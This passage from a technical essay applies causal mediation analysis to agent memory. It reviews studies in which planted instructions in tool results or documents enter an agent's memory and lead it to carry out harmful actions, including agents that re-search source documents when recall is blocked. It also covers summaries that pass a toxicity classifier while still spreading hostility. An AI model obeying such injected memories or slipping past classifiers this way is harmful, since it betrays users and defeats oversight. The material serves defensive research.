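An analyst who can rerun the agent doesn't need the formula, because they can load the memory from a complete clean run into a corrupted run before each turn, as Wu and colleagues did with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

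### Following one error for twelve turns

Xiao and colleagues instead intervened once and let the conversations continue. They built 144 dialogues of 15 turns, 24 for each of six kinds of remembered fact: constraints, decisions, plans, preferences, profile details and routines. In turn 3, they replaced the assistant's response with either a correct or an erroneous version, and the two versions differed in a single claim. As in a memory swap, they chose separately which version to give the memory updater and which to give the model that wrote the user's next message. This produced four trajectories, with the error in neither the memory nor the message, only the memory, only the message, or both. The response is the cause here, so it isn't a recanting witness.

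Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo3-7B-Instruct, played the assistant. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, played the user and judged the results. Xiao and colleagues measured whether the memory contained the error, whether the assistant's ordinary responses did, and whether the assistant repeated the error when asked about the fact directly. They also compared the probabilities of a wrong and a right answer, per token (a word or part of a word):

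preference = log₂ P(wrong) / length of wrong − log₂ P(right) / length of right.

The table gives the total effect, which is the average with the error in both places minus the average with no error.

| Outcome | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in memory, next turn | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Error in answer to a direct question, next turn | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Error in ordinary response, next turn | 0.584 | 0.642 |
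| Error in ordinary response, 12 turns later | 0.040 | 0.067 |
| Preference for the wrong answer, next turn | 2.726 bits | 1.646 bits |

The effect on ordinary responses fell by about a fifth per turn on average. By the last turn, it was a net difference of five dialogues out of 125 for Qwen and eight out of 120 for OLMo. The error lasted longer in memory and in answers to direct questions, so a company that checks only its assistant's ordinary responses could wrongly conclude that the error is gone.

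Errors that entered through memory had larger effects on memory, direct answers and preference than errors that entered through the question. Wu and colleagues found the opposite for their financial adviser, but their false tool results returned at every step, while the error here appeared once. The interactions between the two routes were mostly negative or close to zero. Xiao and colleagues suggest that once one route has produced the error, the other adds little.

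How errors persisted also depended on the kind of fact. For Qwen, errors about preferences lasted longest and memory contributed more to them, while errors about plans and routines depended more on the user's later questions. For OLMo, errors about plans lasted longest.

The judge came from the same model family as one of the assistants, so Xiao and colleagues had another model, GLM-5.2, judge all 35,280 outcomes again. The two judges agreed on 91.9% of them. GLM found fewer errors overall, but all 72 total effects kept their direction, and memory remained the stronger route.

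Finally, they tested repairs on Qwen by restoring parts of the conversation to their error-free versions just before the third turn after the error. The residual effect in the next table is how much more often the assistant gave the wrong answer to direct questions than in the clean trajectory.

| What they restored | Mean residual effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.178 | – |
| Dialogue history and previous response | 0.129 | 27.5% |
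| Memory | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

The two repairs remove 0.049 and 0.125 when done separately, a total of 0.174, and 0.175 when done together, so there is almost no interaction for the separate repairs to count twice. The 98.3% is weak evidence of how well repair would work in practice, because restoring both parts recreates the clean conversation, and a company dealing with a real incident would rarely have a clean copy to restore. The figure is more useful as a check that nothing else carried the error.

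### What the route labels cover

Xiao and colleagues kept only dialogues in which the correct response left the memory clean and the erroneous response put the error into it. That left 125 of the 144 dialogues for Qwen and 120 for OLMo. This selection guarantees the memory effect of 1.0 on the next turn, so that value is not a finding. The comparison among the four trajectories is still fair, because each retained dialogue appears in all of them. The results show what happens once an error is in memory, but not how likely an erroneous response is to put it there.

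How often the memory writer saves an error affects which route looks more important. If an unsaved error leaves no other trace in memory, the memory effect shrinks in proportion to the share of errors saved. Using the repair figures as a rough guide, the memory route would stop being the larger one if the writer saved fewer than about 40% of such errors (0.049 / 0.125).

The labels also describe only where the error entered. An error placed in memory can appear in the next response and prompt a question that assumes it is true. An error placed in the question can appear in the next response and then enter memory. Twelve turns later, part of the "question" effect may well pass through memory, and part of the "memory" effect through questions. The memory effect therefore shows what the company would have gained by keeping the error out of memory in turn 3, not what it would gain by wiping the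 memory in turn 10. The repair experiment measures that second kind of gain, but only for one moment.

The graph also relies on a first-order Markov assumption, that each turn depends only on the previous turn and on what happens in the current one. Many assistants keep the whole conversation in the context window, so an error from turn 3 is still visible in turn 8 even if the memory and the latest question are clean. A human user also remembers earlier turns, and may correct a mistake about their own preferences where a simulated user builds on it. The comparison of the four trajectories doesn't need the assumption, because it comes from an experiment, but the claim that the error can continue only through memory and the next question does. The residual of 0.003 supports that claim for the tested system, at least when the restored dialogue history counts as part of the question route. For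 another agent, an analyst could keep the memory and the latest turn fixed, change only an earlier turn, and see whether the response changes.

### Summaries and stored episodes

In most of these experiments, the assistant kept its memory as a running summary, modelled on the MemoryBank system, and rewrote it after every turn. Xiao and colleagues also tested a memory that stored every exchange as a separate entry and retrieved the three that shared the most words with the current question. The error faded steadily from the summary but stayed in the stored entries, where the effect on memory remained high to the end.

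This is partly a matter of definition, because nothing deletes an episode, so the error stays in the store whether or not the assistant ever retrieves it. But the summary was limited to 256 tokens per update, so the model had to drop details as the conversation grew. It presumably dropped correct details too.

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, discuss when fading should occur. If two memories differ, every update shrinks the difference to at most a fraction c of its size, and both runs receive the same new inputs, then

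difference after k updates ≤ cᵏ × initial difference.

With c = 0.8, less than 7% of the difference would remain after 12 updates. But the inputs don't stay the same if the error changes what the user asks or what the agent does, and a language model's rewriting may not shrink every difference.

Choi and colleagues also followed one agent whose summary wrongly placed it in a bathroom with a metal pot containing an unknown substance. The agent was in a kitchen, and the pot was empty. The next update corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot, which remained even after the agent observed the empty pot several more times. That claim later became ambiguous and then disappeared without any correction, while the wrong location came back. They chose this run after seeing the results, so it shows that errors in a summary can persist and return, but not how often this happens.

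Other results suggest that errors often don't fade. *MemDoctor* (2026) inserted false values into an agent's memory and found that 80% remained at the end of the dialogue. These values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence for the answer, but by only 10 points when other records or saved images supported it. An old error may therefore do little harm until the correct record disappears. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent that kept rewriting its lessons in place scored 43.2% on one test, compared with 50.0% when it only added lessons and 76.6% when it kept the raw records. The paper attributes the decline to small errors that build up because each update rewrites the output of earlier updates.

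### How a deleted error returns

An error can also come back after somebody deletes it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. A false rule leads to an action, the agent stores a record of the action, and a later summary of such records produces the rule again. If the company deletes "Supplier invoices: no approval needed" after a month, the assistant's task records may still show six unapproved payments to the supplier. The memory writer could reasonably infer from those records that these invoices need no approval.

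They split the chance of this into three parts. Let q be the probability that the writer works from at least one record made under a faulty rule, α the probability that it then produces a faulty rule, and η the probability that the agent saves that rule. The chance that all three happen in one round of summarising is

q · α · η.

With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the chance that the rule returns in a single round is 18%. If the rounds were independent and these values stayed the same, the chance of it returning within ten rounds would be 86%.

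Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Wang and colleagues marked a rule as suspect when tasks that used it failed more often than others. In most of the six settings they examined, rules derived from records made under a suspect rule were more often suspect themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But a rule's tasks could also fail more often because the agent used it for harder tasks, and they say the comparison can't establish cause and effect.

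They also compared agents that stored the rules they inferred with agents that used each rule for one task and then discarded it. Discarding the rules raised the success rate in all four settings. The largest gain was from 26.7% to 54.7%, and the smallest was from 92.7% to 96.0%. This shows that stored rules did harm overall, but it doesn't show how much of the harm came from errors that reproduced. Both kinds of agent kept their task records, so errors could still return through those.

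Because an error can re-enter a dialogue after disappearing, an average decay curve also can't show whether errors are gone permanently. An average effect of 0.040 after 12 turns could mean that the error had disappeared permanently from nearly every dialogue, or that it was absent on that turn and would return in some of them. To distinguish these cases, an analyst has to follow each dialogue separately and count how often an error reappears after a turn without it.

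In the supplier example, deleting the note leaves behind every record and later note that came from it. If the company logs each retrieval, it can trace them. It can then delete the later notes that repeat the rule, and either remove the affected payment records from what the memory writer reads or mark those payments as mistakes.

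## Writing, recall and routes that replace each other

The memory route from Monday's page to Thursday's payment has four steps, which we have so far treated as a single link. The memory writer has to save the false rule, the note has to survive until Thursday, the assistant has to retrieve it, and the assistant has to act on it. A company that knows how these steps work may find a less drastic repair than wiping the memory, such as changing how the assistant searches its notes.

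### Success rates along the chain

Security researchers usually report a success rate for each step. *MemSecBench* (2026) measures how often harmful content enters an agent's memory and stays there, and how often the agent then recalls it and acts on it. The second rate covers only the cases in which the first step succeeded. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also measures later influence only among successful writes. Rates of this kind multiply:

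P(saved, retrieved and acted on) = P(saved) · P(retrieved | saved) · P(acted on | saved and retrieved).

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems in this way. The agents worked through series of tasks involving email, travel, banking and Slack. Only one tool result, in the first session, contained a planted instruction. Each later session started with an empty context apart from what the memory system retrieved for the new task, so the instruction could reach later tasks only through memory. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna in series that stayed within one domain.

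| Memory system | Runs that stored the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Agent obeyed, among those tasks | Agent obeyed, among all later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti (graph of facts) | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% |
| Letta (layered memory) | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
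| Memora (facts linked to full records) | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% |

The retrieval rate covers all runs, including those that stored nothing. Multiplying it by the next column gives the last column, so the agents obeyed only in tasks where they had retrieved the instruction.

The rates show where systems differ. Graphiti almost always stored the instruction but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. In one banking run, it kept the planted text word for word in a stored record, but its search returned only facts extracted from the record, which left out the instruction. Yang and colleagues also had a model rewrite the instruction to suit each memory system. With Letta, this raised the agent's rate of obeying from 24% to 64% of tasks where the instruction was retrieved, while retrieval rose only from 65% to 72%. With Mem0, the instruction also entered memory more often, in 77% of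 runs instead of 61%.

Acting on a memory can take several steps too. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) pairs each run with one that has no memory, and shows the agent a memory at the first step only, at every step, or from the third step onward. This tests whether the memory changes the agent's first action, whether that change carries forward, and whether an agent already following one course of action resists new guidance. The success rate at any one of these stages only partly indicates the final outcome.

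### Why the product is not a causal effect

Suppose the supplier's assistant searches its notes on Thursday instead of reading them all. As in the original example, the memory writer saves the false rule after 80% of corrupted pages and never after clean ones. If the note exists, the search finds it in 75% of sessions with a corrupted page and 50% of those with a clean one, because the corrupted page mentions approval, which makes the assistant more likely to search for that word. The payment rates are unchanged, but "false note" now means a false note that the assistant has retrieved.

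With a corrupted page on both days, the chain succeeds in 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 54% of sessions. The assistant makes an unapproved payment in 66% of sessions overall, because it also pays in some sessions without the note. Deleting the note would lower that rate by 36 percentage points, to 30%. The other 18 points of the 54% are payments that the page would have caused even without the note.

The 36 points also cannot be divided among the steps. Preventing the writer from saving the rule removes all 36, and so does preventing the search from finding it. Halving either step's success rate removes 18, even though one rate is 80% and the other is 75%.

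Conditional rates can also mislead when compared between systems, because different runs may reach a given step in each. Suppose an assistant obeys bluntly worded notes 90% of the time and cautious ones 10% of the time. One memory writer always saves the rule, using each wording half of the time, so the assistant obeys 50% of the notes. Another saves the rule only when it would word it bluntly, which is half of the time, so the assistant obeys 90% of the notes. The assistant treats each wording the same way with both writers, but it looks far more gullible with the second, even though the share of all runs in which it obeys falls from 50% to 45%. *MemSecBench* describes its rates as descriptive because it ran each case only once per configuration, and notes that its comparisons of exploitation between memory systems cover only each system's successful writes.

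Replacing a step with a perfect version does measure an effect. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) looks for the causes of forgotten facts by first giving the agent perfect retrieval from its own memory, and then giving it the relevant parts of the original history. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) uses similar replacements to split the total loss of accuracy:

1 − a_normal = (a_stored − a_normal) + (a_raw − a_stored) + (1 − a_raw)

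Here a_normal is the accuracy with ordinary retrieval, a_stored is the accuracy when the model receives the stored items that contain the answer, and a_raw is the accuracy when it receives the original evidence. The three terms are the losses from retrieval, building the memory, and reading. When the memory stored chunks of the original text, retrieval caused 81% of the loss. When it stored notes, retrieval caused only 6%, which suggests that content in the notes was missing or unusable. An analyst could study a false note in the same way by making the search always or never return it.

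### Two mediators in a row

In causal terms, the stored notes (M₁) and the retrieved notes (M₂) are sequential mediators, because one affects the other. Zhou (2020), in *Semiparametric Estimation for Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Causally Ordered Mediators*, lists the four possible paths from a cause to an outcome. For the supplier page they are:

X → Y

X → M₂ → Y

X → M₁ → Y

X → M₁ → M₂ → Y

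The second path exists because Thursday's page changes what the assistant searches for. The third path would exist only if the stored notes could affect the payment without the assistant retrieving them, for example if the payment software read the same file.

Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, counted the ways to divide a total effect among such paths. Each path's effect has eight definitions, because each of the other three paths can carry either the clean or the corrupted version. With three mediators, there are eight paths and 128 definitions for each. Data can't identify most of these effects under the usual assumptions. For example, they can't separate the effects of the third and fourth paths, because M₁ is a recanting witness.

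Zhou therefore groups all the paths that go through M₁. Write ψ(a₁, a₂, a) for the average outcome when the notes follow page a₁, the search responds to page a₂, and the payment decision responds directly to page a:

ψ(a₁, a₂, a) = E[Y(a, M₁(a₁), M₂(a₂, M₁(a₁)))]

The total effect then has three identifiable parts:

ψ(1, 1, 1) − ψ(0, 0, 0) = [ψ(0, 0, 1) − ψ(0, 0, 0)] + [ψ(0, 1, 1) − ψ(0, 0, 1)] + [ψ(1, 1, 1) − ψ(0, 1, 1)].

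For the supplier page, this splits the total effect of 0.64 into 0.28 for the direct route, 0 for the page's influence on the search and 0.36 for the stored notes. The search part is zero because a clean page on Monday leaves no false note for the search to find. If the analyst instead corrupts the notes first, then the direct route, and the search last, the parts are 0.16 for the notes, 0.36 for the direct route and 0.12 for the search. Two mediators allow six such orders, and the parts add up to the correct total in all of them. The losses in the model-upgrade study also depend on the order in which the researchers replace the steps.

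In *Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways*, Kundu, Chen and Song (2026) define a separate effect for each of the four paths, and these effects add up to the total effect. Three of them require the first mediator to have both its clean and corrupted values in the same run, so they need stronger assumptions than Zhou's. The method also requires mediators to be continuous quantities, such as birth weight, and a stored note is not a continuous quantity.

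This is easier in agents whose stored notes can reach the model only through a retrieval step that the developer logs, because the third path then doesn't exist and the remaining three can be separated. The developer can also test them by changing the stored notes and letting the search run, or by changing only what the search returns.

### Where a retrieved record came from

Yang and colleagues traced a planted instruction by comparing the agent's memory before and after the session in which the agent read it. They labelled an entry "original" if it contained the instruction and that session had created or changed the entry. They call it persistence when a later task retrieves an original entry, and propagation when the task retrieves the instruction from an entry that a later session created or rewrote. They excluded retrieved memory from the record that each session passed to the memory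 system, so a session couldn't copy an old entry just by having it in context.

Of the tasks that retrieved the instruction, 60% to 82% retrieved it only from original entries, depending on the memory system. Another 1% to 8% retrieved it only from later entries, and 13% to 32% retrieved it from both. When the instruction was rewritten for each memory system, the share that retrieved it from both rose to between 20% and 53%.

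This kind of trace shows how the text reached the agent, but not whether it caused the behaviour. Even when agents retrieved the original version of the instruction, they disobeyed it in about three quarters or more of the tasks. When a task retrieves both an original entry and a copy, the analyst would have to rerun it without the original, without the copy, and without both to find out whether either alone would have been enough to produce the behaviour.

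Corruption can also enter the context through a harmless memory entry. Memora stores short facts with links to the full records of the sessions they came from. In one run, its search returned 12 facts and then added seven linked records. The search did not return the record with the planted instruction directly, but a harmless fact linked to it, so Memora added it to the context.

In the supplier example, a note saying "Deliveries take five days" could bring back the whole record of Monday's session, including the false claim about approval. A company that checked only the search results would find nothing wrong. If it deleted one note at a time to see which deletion stopped the payment, it might blame the note about deliveries. That note is on the causal path, but it is true, and deleting it would leave the false claim in memory, where another link could bring it back.

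### When one route replaces another

Removing a step is informative only if the agent doesn't reach the same content another way. Leong (2026) tested this in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* with two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.1. In the first of four sessions, the agent searched a collection of company documents, one of which contained a harmful standing instruction, and saved the rules it found. Two ordinary sessions followed. In the last session, the agent received a routine task in which it could carry out the instruction. The agent had separate tools for recalling a stored entry, listing the names of stored entries, and searching the documents.

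Leong compared eight conditions that differed only in the last session, using 1,893 runs. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent carried out the instruction.

| Last session | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tools available | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| No recall tool | 0 of 95 | 74 of 99 |
| No recall or list tool | 17 of 99 | 45 of 100 |
| Recall tool present, but it returns nothing | 0 of 85 | 0 of 210 |
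| Recalled text carries a label saying it is not validated | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Standing instructions forbid acting on remembered rules | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| No recall tool or document search | 0 of 173 | 0 of 285 |
| No recall tool, list tool or document search | 0 of 194 | 0 of 253 |

When recall worked, neither model searched the documents in the last session of any run in which it misbehaved. Without the recall tool, GPT-5.1 misbehaved in 75% of runs, and in each of those runs it had searched the documents again and found the original instruction. When the recall tool was present but returned nothing, neither model searched the documents at all.

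Both ways of "switching memory off" deprive the agent of the stored rule, but they give opposite answers about GPT-5.1. An analyst who removed the tool and subtracted would credit memory with about 25% of the misbehaviour. One who made the tool return nothing would credit it with 100%. To see why, write Y(m, s) for the outcome with recalled text m, where s = 1 if the agent searches for the source in the last session and s = 0 otherwise. The runs then give:

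All tools available: Y(rule, 0)

Recall returns nothing: Y(none, 0)

No recall tool: Y(none, S),

where S is the agent's own response to the missing tool. Removing the tool therefore changes two things at once. The 75% is a fact about what GPT-5.1 does when it has no recall tool, and it doesn't measure how much the documents contributed in the last session while recall worked. According to the logs, the agent didn't use them then.

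A regression on logs from normal operation could not have predicted the 75% either, because those logs contain no misbehaving run in which the agent fetched the source in the last session. Blocking one route here causes the agent to open the other. This differs from the earlier case of an assistant that skips approval if it sees the rule in either the page or the note, because both texts are already in that assistant's context.

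The relevant figure depends on the question. A company that plans to remove the recall tool needs to know that GPT-5.1 would still misbehave in most runs. To explain past behaviour, a company has to keep the agent's searches as they were, either by rerunning the session with the search results fixed or by removing the document search as well.

The second search is part of the direct route under the earlier definition, although memory may still prompt it. GPT-5.1 fell back on the documents more often when it could list its stored entries (75%) than when it couldn't (45%). GPT-4.1-mini did so less often when it could list them (0%) than when it couldn't (17%).

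Leong calls the experiment causal mediation but says that it does not estimate formal direct and indirect effects. Estimating the total indirect effect requires giving the agent the memory it would have had after reading a clean document, and none of the eight conditions does this. A failed recall isn't the same as a harmless memory, because the agent may respond to the failure itself.

An empty result is also not always the cleaner intervention. In another experiment, Leong tested Qwen-3-32B with its visible reasoning switched on. Without the recall tool, the model never misbehaved in 40 runs. When the tool returned nothing, the model reasoned that the entry existed but was unavailable, searched the documents, and misbehaved in all 40 runs. The evidence is weak because Leong did not rerun these two conditions, and related results for the same model with reasoning switched off failed to reproduce.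 Still, it is enough to show that an analyst has to check how the agent responds to each way of blocking memory.

Whether GPT-5.1 fell back on the documents depended on the test. It never did so in a separate set of 10 runs, in which Leong removed the recall tool from all four sessions and left out a sentence telling the agent not to ask for clarification. The two tests were also run on different dates, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

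### The fault that reversed a result

An earlier version of the paper concluded that removing the recall tool made misbehaviour more common. With all tools available, GPT-4.1-mini had misbehaved in 0 of 76 runs and GPT-5.1 in 1 of 108, so GPT-5.1's 75% misbehaviour rate without recall looked like a large increase.

The cause was a bug in Leong's code, which passed an extra argument to the memory tool and shifted the others by one place. The tool stored the entry's name as its content and discarded the rule. When the agent recalled the entry, it got back a single useless word, so the supposed baseline was close to the condition in which recall returns nothing.

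To confirm the explanation, Leong ran GPT-5.1 in a related test on the same day with and without the fault. The model misbehaved in all 10 runs after the fix and in none of the 10 with the fault restored. The corrected baseline in the main experiment is 50 of 50 for both models, and Leong withdrew the earlier conclusion.

The repair covered only the three conditions in which the agent recalls the stored text, for which Leong collected new data in September 2026. The other five still use runs from July, in which the fault had already damaged the stored entries. Leong also set the randomness of word choice to zero in September but left it unspecified in July. The fall from 100% to 75% for GPT-5.1 therefore mixes the effect of removing recall with differences in date, settings and stored content. GPT-4.1-mini's results in related experiments had ranged from 15% to 60% across testing sessions,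 so a 25-point gap is not reliable.

The comparison between a missing recall tool and an empty one is much more reliable, because both sets of runs come from July and had the same fault, and their results differ by 75 percentage points. It doesn't show how often GPT-5.1 would search the documents if its memory held the intact rule under a descriptive entry name.

### Checks that would have caught it

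Checking the memory's contents after the first session would have revealed the fault immediately. Leong's code counted a write as successful when the agent called the save tool, and by that measure everything had worked. This measure can mislead even when the software works correctly. In the later tests of 29 models, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash called the save tool in 8, 10 and 6 of 10 runs respectively, but never stored the key detail of the instruction.

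Misbehavior also varied with the wording of the stored memory. In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents misbehaved in 11 of the 17 runs where they had stored the instruction as a plain directive, and in none of the 23 where they had stored a warning, a request to verify the rule, or nothing relevant. Leong calls this an association because the agent in each run wrote its own memory. Randomly assigning plain and cautious records to agents would show how much the wording itself matters.

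A positive control is a condition in which researchers already expect an effect, so a result of zero there shows that the test is broken. Leong's written plan included a similar check, which required replacing any model that misbehaved in fewer than 10% of runs with all tools available. Both models fell below that threshold, but the experiment went ahead with them. Replacing them would not have fixed the code, but investigating why both had failed might have led to a fix.

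Each step of the chain needs its own control. In an earlier test, the document collection was empty, so the 21 models had no harmful instruction to find, and none misbehaved in ten runs each. When the document containing the instruction was in place, three Gemini models that had seemed resistant carried out the instruction in 1, 5 and 10 of 10 runs.

The last step can fail in the same way. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 each had 40 runs without misbehaviour, but the harmful act required sending a message, while the task asked only for a draft, and they almost never sent one. When a new task supplied the content and asked them to send the message, they carried out the instruction in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs respectively. GPT-5.1, the positive control, carried it out in all 20, which showed that the new task didn't itself prevent the behaviour.

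An intervention meant for one step can also disturb an earlier one. In a separate test of six models, removing the recall tool for the whole run made five of them save little or nothing in the first session. Their misbehaviour fell to zero, but this didn't show that recall was necessary, because most runs had no stored instruction to recall. Leong now attributes an effect to a defence only if the protected and unprotected runs don't differ systematically before the defence takes effect.

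For the supplier example, the company should confirm that Monday's notes contain the false rule before it changes anything on Thursday. It should also include runs in which the assistant reads a plainly worded false note and has an invoice ready to pay. If the assistant still doesn't pay without approval, a zero in the other runs gives no information about the memory route. The company should also log every page and document the assistant opens on Thursday, because the assistant may respond to the missing note by visiting the supplier's page again.

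## When the memory is a summary written by a model

Most of the calculations so far use a single yes-or-no variable for whether the assistant's notes contain the false rule. This is reasonable for a list of short notes. But when a language model condenses a whole session into a paragraph, the mediator is the text of that paragraph, which is rarely the same in any two sessions. To compare sessions, an analyst has to reduce these texts to a simpler form.

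In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) define a codebook function, g, that turns each document into something simpler, such as a category or a score. It can be a keyword search, a trained classifier or instructions for human coders. No single g is correct, because different questions need different ones. They discuss texts as outcomes and texts as treatments. The page affects the summary, and the summary affects the payment, so the summary is both an outcome and a treatment and has the difficulties of both.

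### The label is not the memory

Let g(M) = 1 if the summary contains the false rule. The assistant reads M and never sees g(M). Replacing the summary with its label therefore requires an assumption that Egami and colleagues take from Fong and Grimmer's work on text treatments, called sufficiency. For the supplier example it is:

If g(m) = g(m′), then E[Y(x, m)] = E[Y(x, m′)].

In words, two summaries with the same label must lead to the same payment rate on average. Egami and colleagues give the example of two candidate biographies that both mention military service, but one adds that the candidate was dishonourably discharged. Voters would be unlikely to respond to both in the same way.

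The assumption can fail even when the label classifies every note correctly. Suppose every summary of a corrupted page, including the 20% that omit the false rule, mentions that the supplier dislikes delays. In the original example, the assistant paid without approval in 30% of sessions with a corrupted page and no false rule in memory. Suppose this rate would be 15% without the remark about delays. An analyst who uses the label finds a direct effect of 0.28 and a memory effect of 0.48. A summary of a clean page contains neither the rule nor the remark, so the true direct effect is 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13 and the true memory effect is 0.78 − 0.15 = 0.63.

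A memory swap avoids this error because it moves the whole text, so the analyst has to label only the outcome. But a swap shows only that the summary mattered, not which part of it. To find out whether a label leaves something out, the company can take several summaries with the same label, run each many times with the same page, and check whether the payment rates differ by more than chance would explain.

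### What else comes with the false rule

Besides changing a sentence in a summary, a corrupted page may change the summary's tone, its length and what the model leaves out. *Text-Transport* (2023) uses "natural effect" for the effect of a text's attribute together with whatever usually accompanies it. Optimism, for example, nearly always comes with positive emotion. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) instead defines an isolated effect, for which the rest of the text must have the same distribution with and without the attribute.

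A full swap gives the natural version, which shows what would have happened if the page had been clean. The isolated version shows the effect of deleting only the false sentence. These can differ a lot. Suppose the writer has a limit of 80 words, and the supplier's claim takes the place of a reminder that a manager must approve every invoice. Deleting the claim doesn't bring the reminder back, so the assistant may still pay without approval.

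The position of a sentence can also change its effect. In *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, Nakamura and Imai (2026) applied their method to a randomised experiment on the Hong Kong protests and found that the effect of a text feature depended critically on where it appeared in the text. Du notes that language models recall information from the middle of a long context less reliably than from its beginning or end. A false rule in the first line of a summary may therefore have a larger effect than the same rule halfway down.

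To estimate the isolated effect, the company needs matched summaries that differ only in the false rule. It could ask a model to remove the rule and change nothing else, but models rarely make only the requested change. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers. They used GPT-4o to change one attribute of an answer at a time, but it also corrected typos nearly every time. When they reversed the sentiment of some answers and then reversed it back, the scores did not return to their original distribution.

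Their solution is to rewrite twice and compare the two rewritten texts with each other. For a summary that contains the false rule, the estimate is

payment rate after removing the rule and putting it back − payment rate after removing it.

Suppose the assistant, facing a corrupted page, pays without approval in 90% of runs with the original summary and would do so in 30% if the summary lacked only the rule. The rewriting model also tidies the text, which lowers either rate by 5 points. Comparing the original with the rewrite that lacks the rule gives 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. Comparing a rewrite that keeps the rule with the one that lacks it gives 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60, which matches the correct effect of 0.90 − 0.30.

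This works if two conditions hold. The side effects of rewriting must be the same whether the model is adding or removing the attribute, and they must add to the attribute's effect on the outcome without interacting with it. Both conditions are doubtful here. A model that removes a false rule may add a warning that it would not add when inserting one, and tidier text may make the assistant trust the rule more. Reber and colleagues present the conditions as sufficient but do not claim that they generally hold. The company should therefore try rewriting models from different developers, with differently worded instructions, and read a sample of the results.

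### No single clean summary

Consistency is hard to satisfy even for simple mediators. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* describes a rehabilitation trial whose mediator was physical activity, classed as low or high, and says that consistency holds at best approximately in that case.

Defining a clean version of the memory is much harder when the memory is a summary. A blank file, a list of delivery times and a warning about the supplier all lack the false rule, but each could lead to a different payment rate. "Give the assistant a clean summary" could therefore mean several interventions.

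Treating every distinct text as its own intervention brings back the problem of positivity. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) discusses an instructor who wants to write a course description that attracts students. Almost no exact description occurs twice in the university's records, and even if researchers could find the best one, nobody would use it for every course. The company can solve the lack of repetition by giving the same summary to a hundred copies of the assistant, but the result for one summary of one supplier's page is weak evidence about the next supplier.

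A better approach is to define a clean summary as whatever this memory writer produces after reading the clean page. The analyst can sample from this distribution of texts, just as interventional effects use random draws of the mediator. For summaries, an effect defined this way is clearer than the controlled direct effect, which critics of natural effects usually regard as the safer quantity. "The effect of the page when the memory contains no false rule" is ambiguous until somebody specifies the rest of the text.

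The company should draw several summaries for each version of the page, because a single one may be untypical. With S summaries and R runs of each, the standard error of the payment rate is

√[between-summary variance / S + within-summary variance / (SR)].

For corrupted pages in the original example, the between-summary variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.30)² = 0.058, and the within-summary variance is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.114. With 100 runs on Thursday, the standard error is 0.24 for one summary run 100 times, 0.08 for ten summaries run ten times each, and 0.04 for 100 summaries run once each. The results apply only to this memory writer, because a new model version or a reworded prompt would produce a different distribution of summaries.

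### Summaries in an unfamiliar setting

Swapped notes have to be plausible in their new setting, which is harder to ensure for a running summary in the middle of a conversation. For example, the summary from a clean run might record that everyone agreed to ask the manager, while in the corrupted run the employee has just written "as we said, no approval needed". The assistant may notice the mismatch and ask what happened, which it would never do in ordinary use, and the experiment then measures its response to a contradiction.

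Wibisono and Wang avoid such combinations by working only with texts that occur. They shift the probabilities of these texts instead of assigning one, so that texts with more of some feature become more common and the others less common. They also limit how strongly the feature can favour any text, which keeps both groups well populated. An analyst could do the same with summaries that could plausibly have followed either page. But this answers a narrower question, and it can't help when every corrupted page leaves an unmistakable trace in the summary.

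### One model as writer and reader

Often the same model writes the summary and later acts on it. The model may then respond to phrasing that a human reviewer or a separate classifier would label harmless. If the analyst measures corruption with that classifier, they will attribute the effect of the phrasing to the direct route.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, studied this kind of hidden influence in simulated Reddit discussions. Each discussion began with a real political post, and agents replied in a chain of four messages. The first agent had instructions to be hostile in one run and constructive in the paired run, while the later agents had neutral instructions. In the main experiment, the later agents saw a running summary of under 80 words and the message they were answering. GPT-4o mini wrote both the messages and the summaries.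 Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored both for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold.

In 200 pairs of runs, every summary scored below the threshold. The average was 0.085 after a hostile first message and 0.0007 after a constructive one. The later agents nevertheless became more hostile, with average scores of 0.141 and 0.001. Wang and colleagues call this memory laundering, because summarising removes the insults but leaves something that still provokes hostile replies. Their measure is the sub-threshold propagation gap:

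gap(τ) = E[toxicity of next message | summary scores below τ, hostile run] − E[toxicity of next message | summary scores below τ, constructive run].

At τ = 0.5 the gap was 0.140. In discussions that branched like a tree, it was 0.049.

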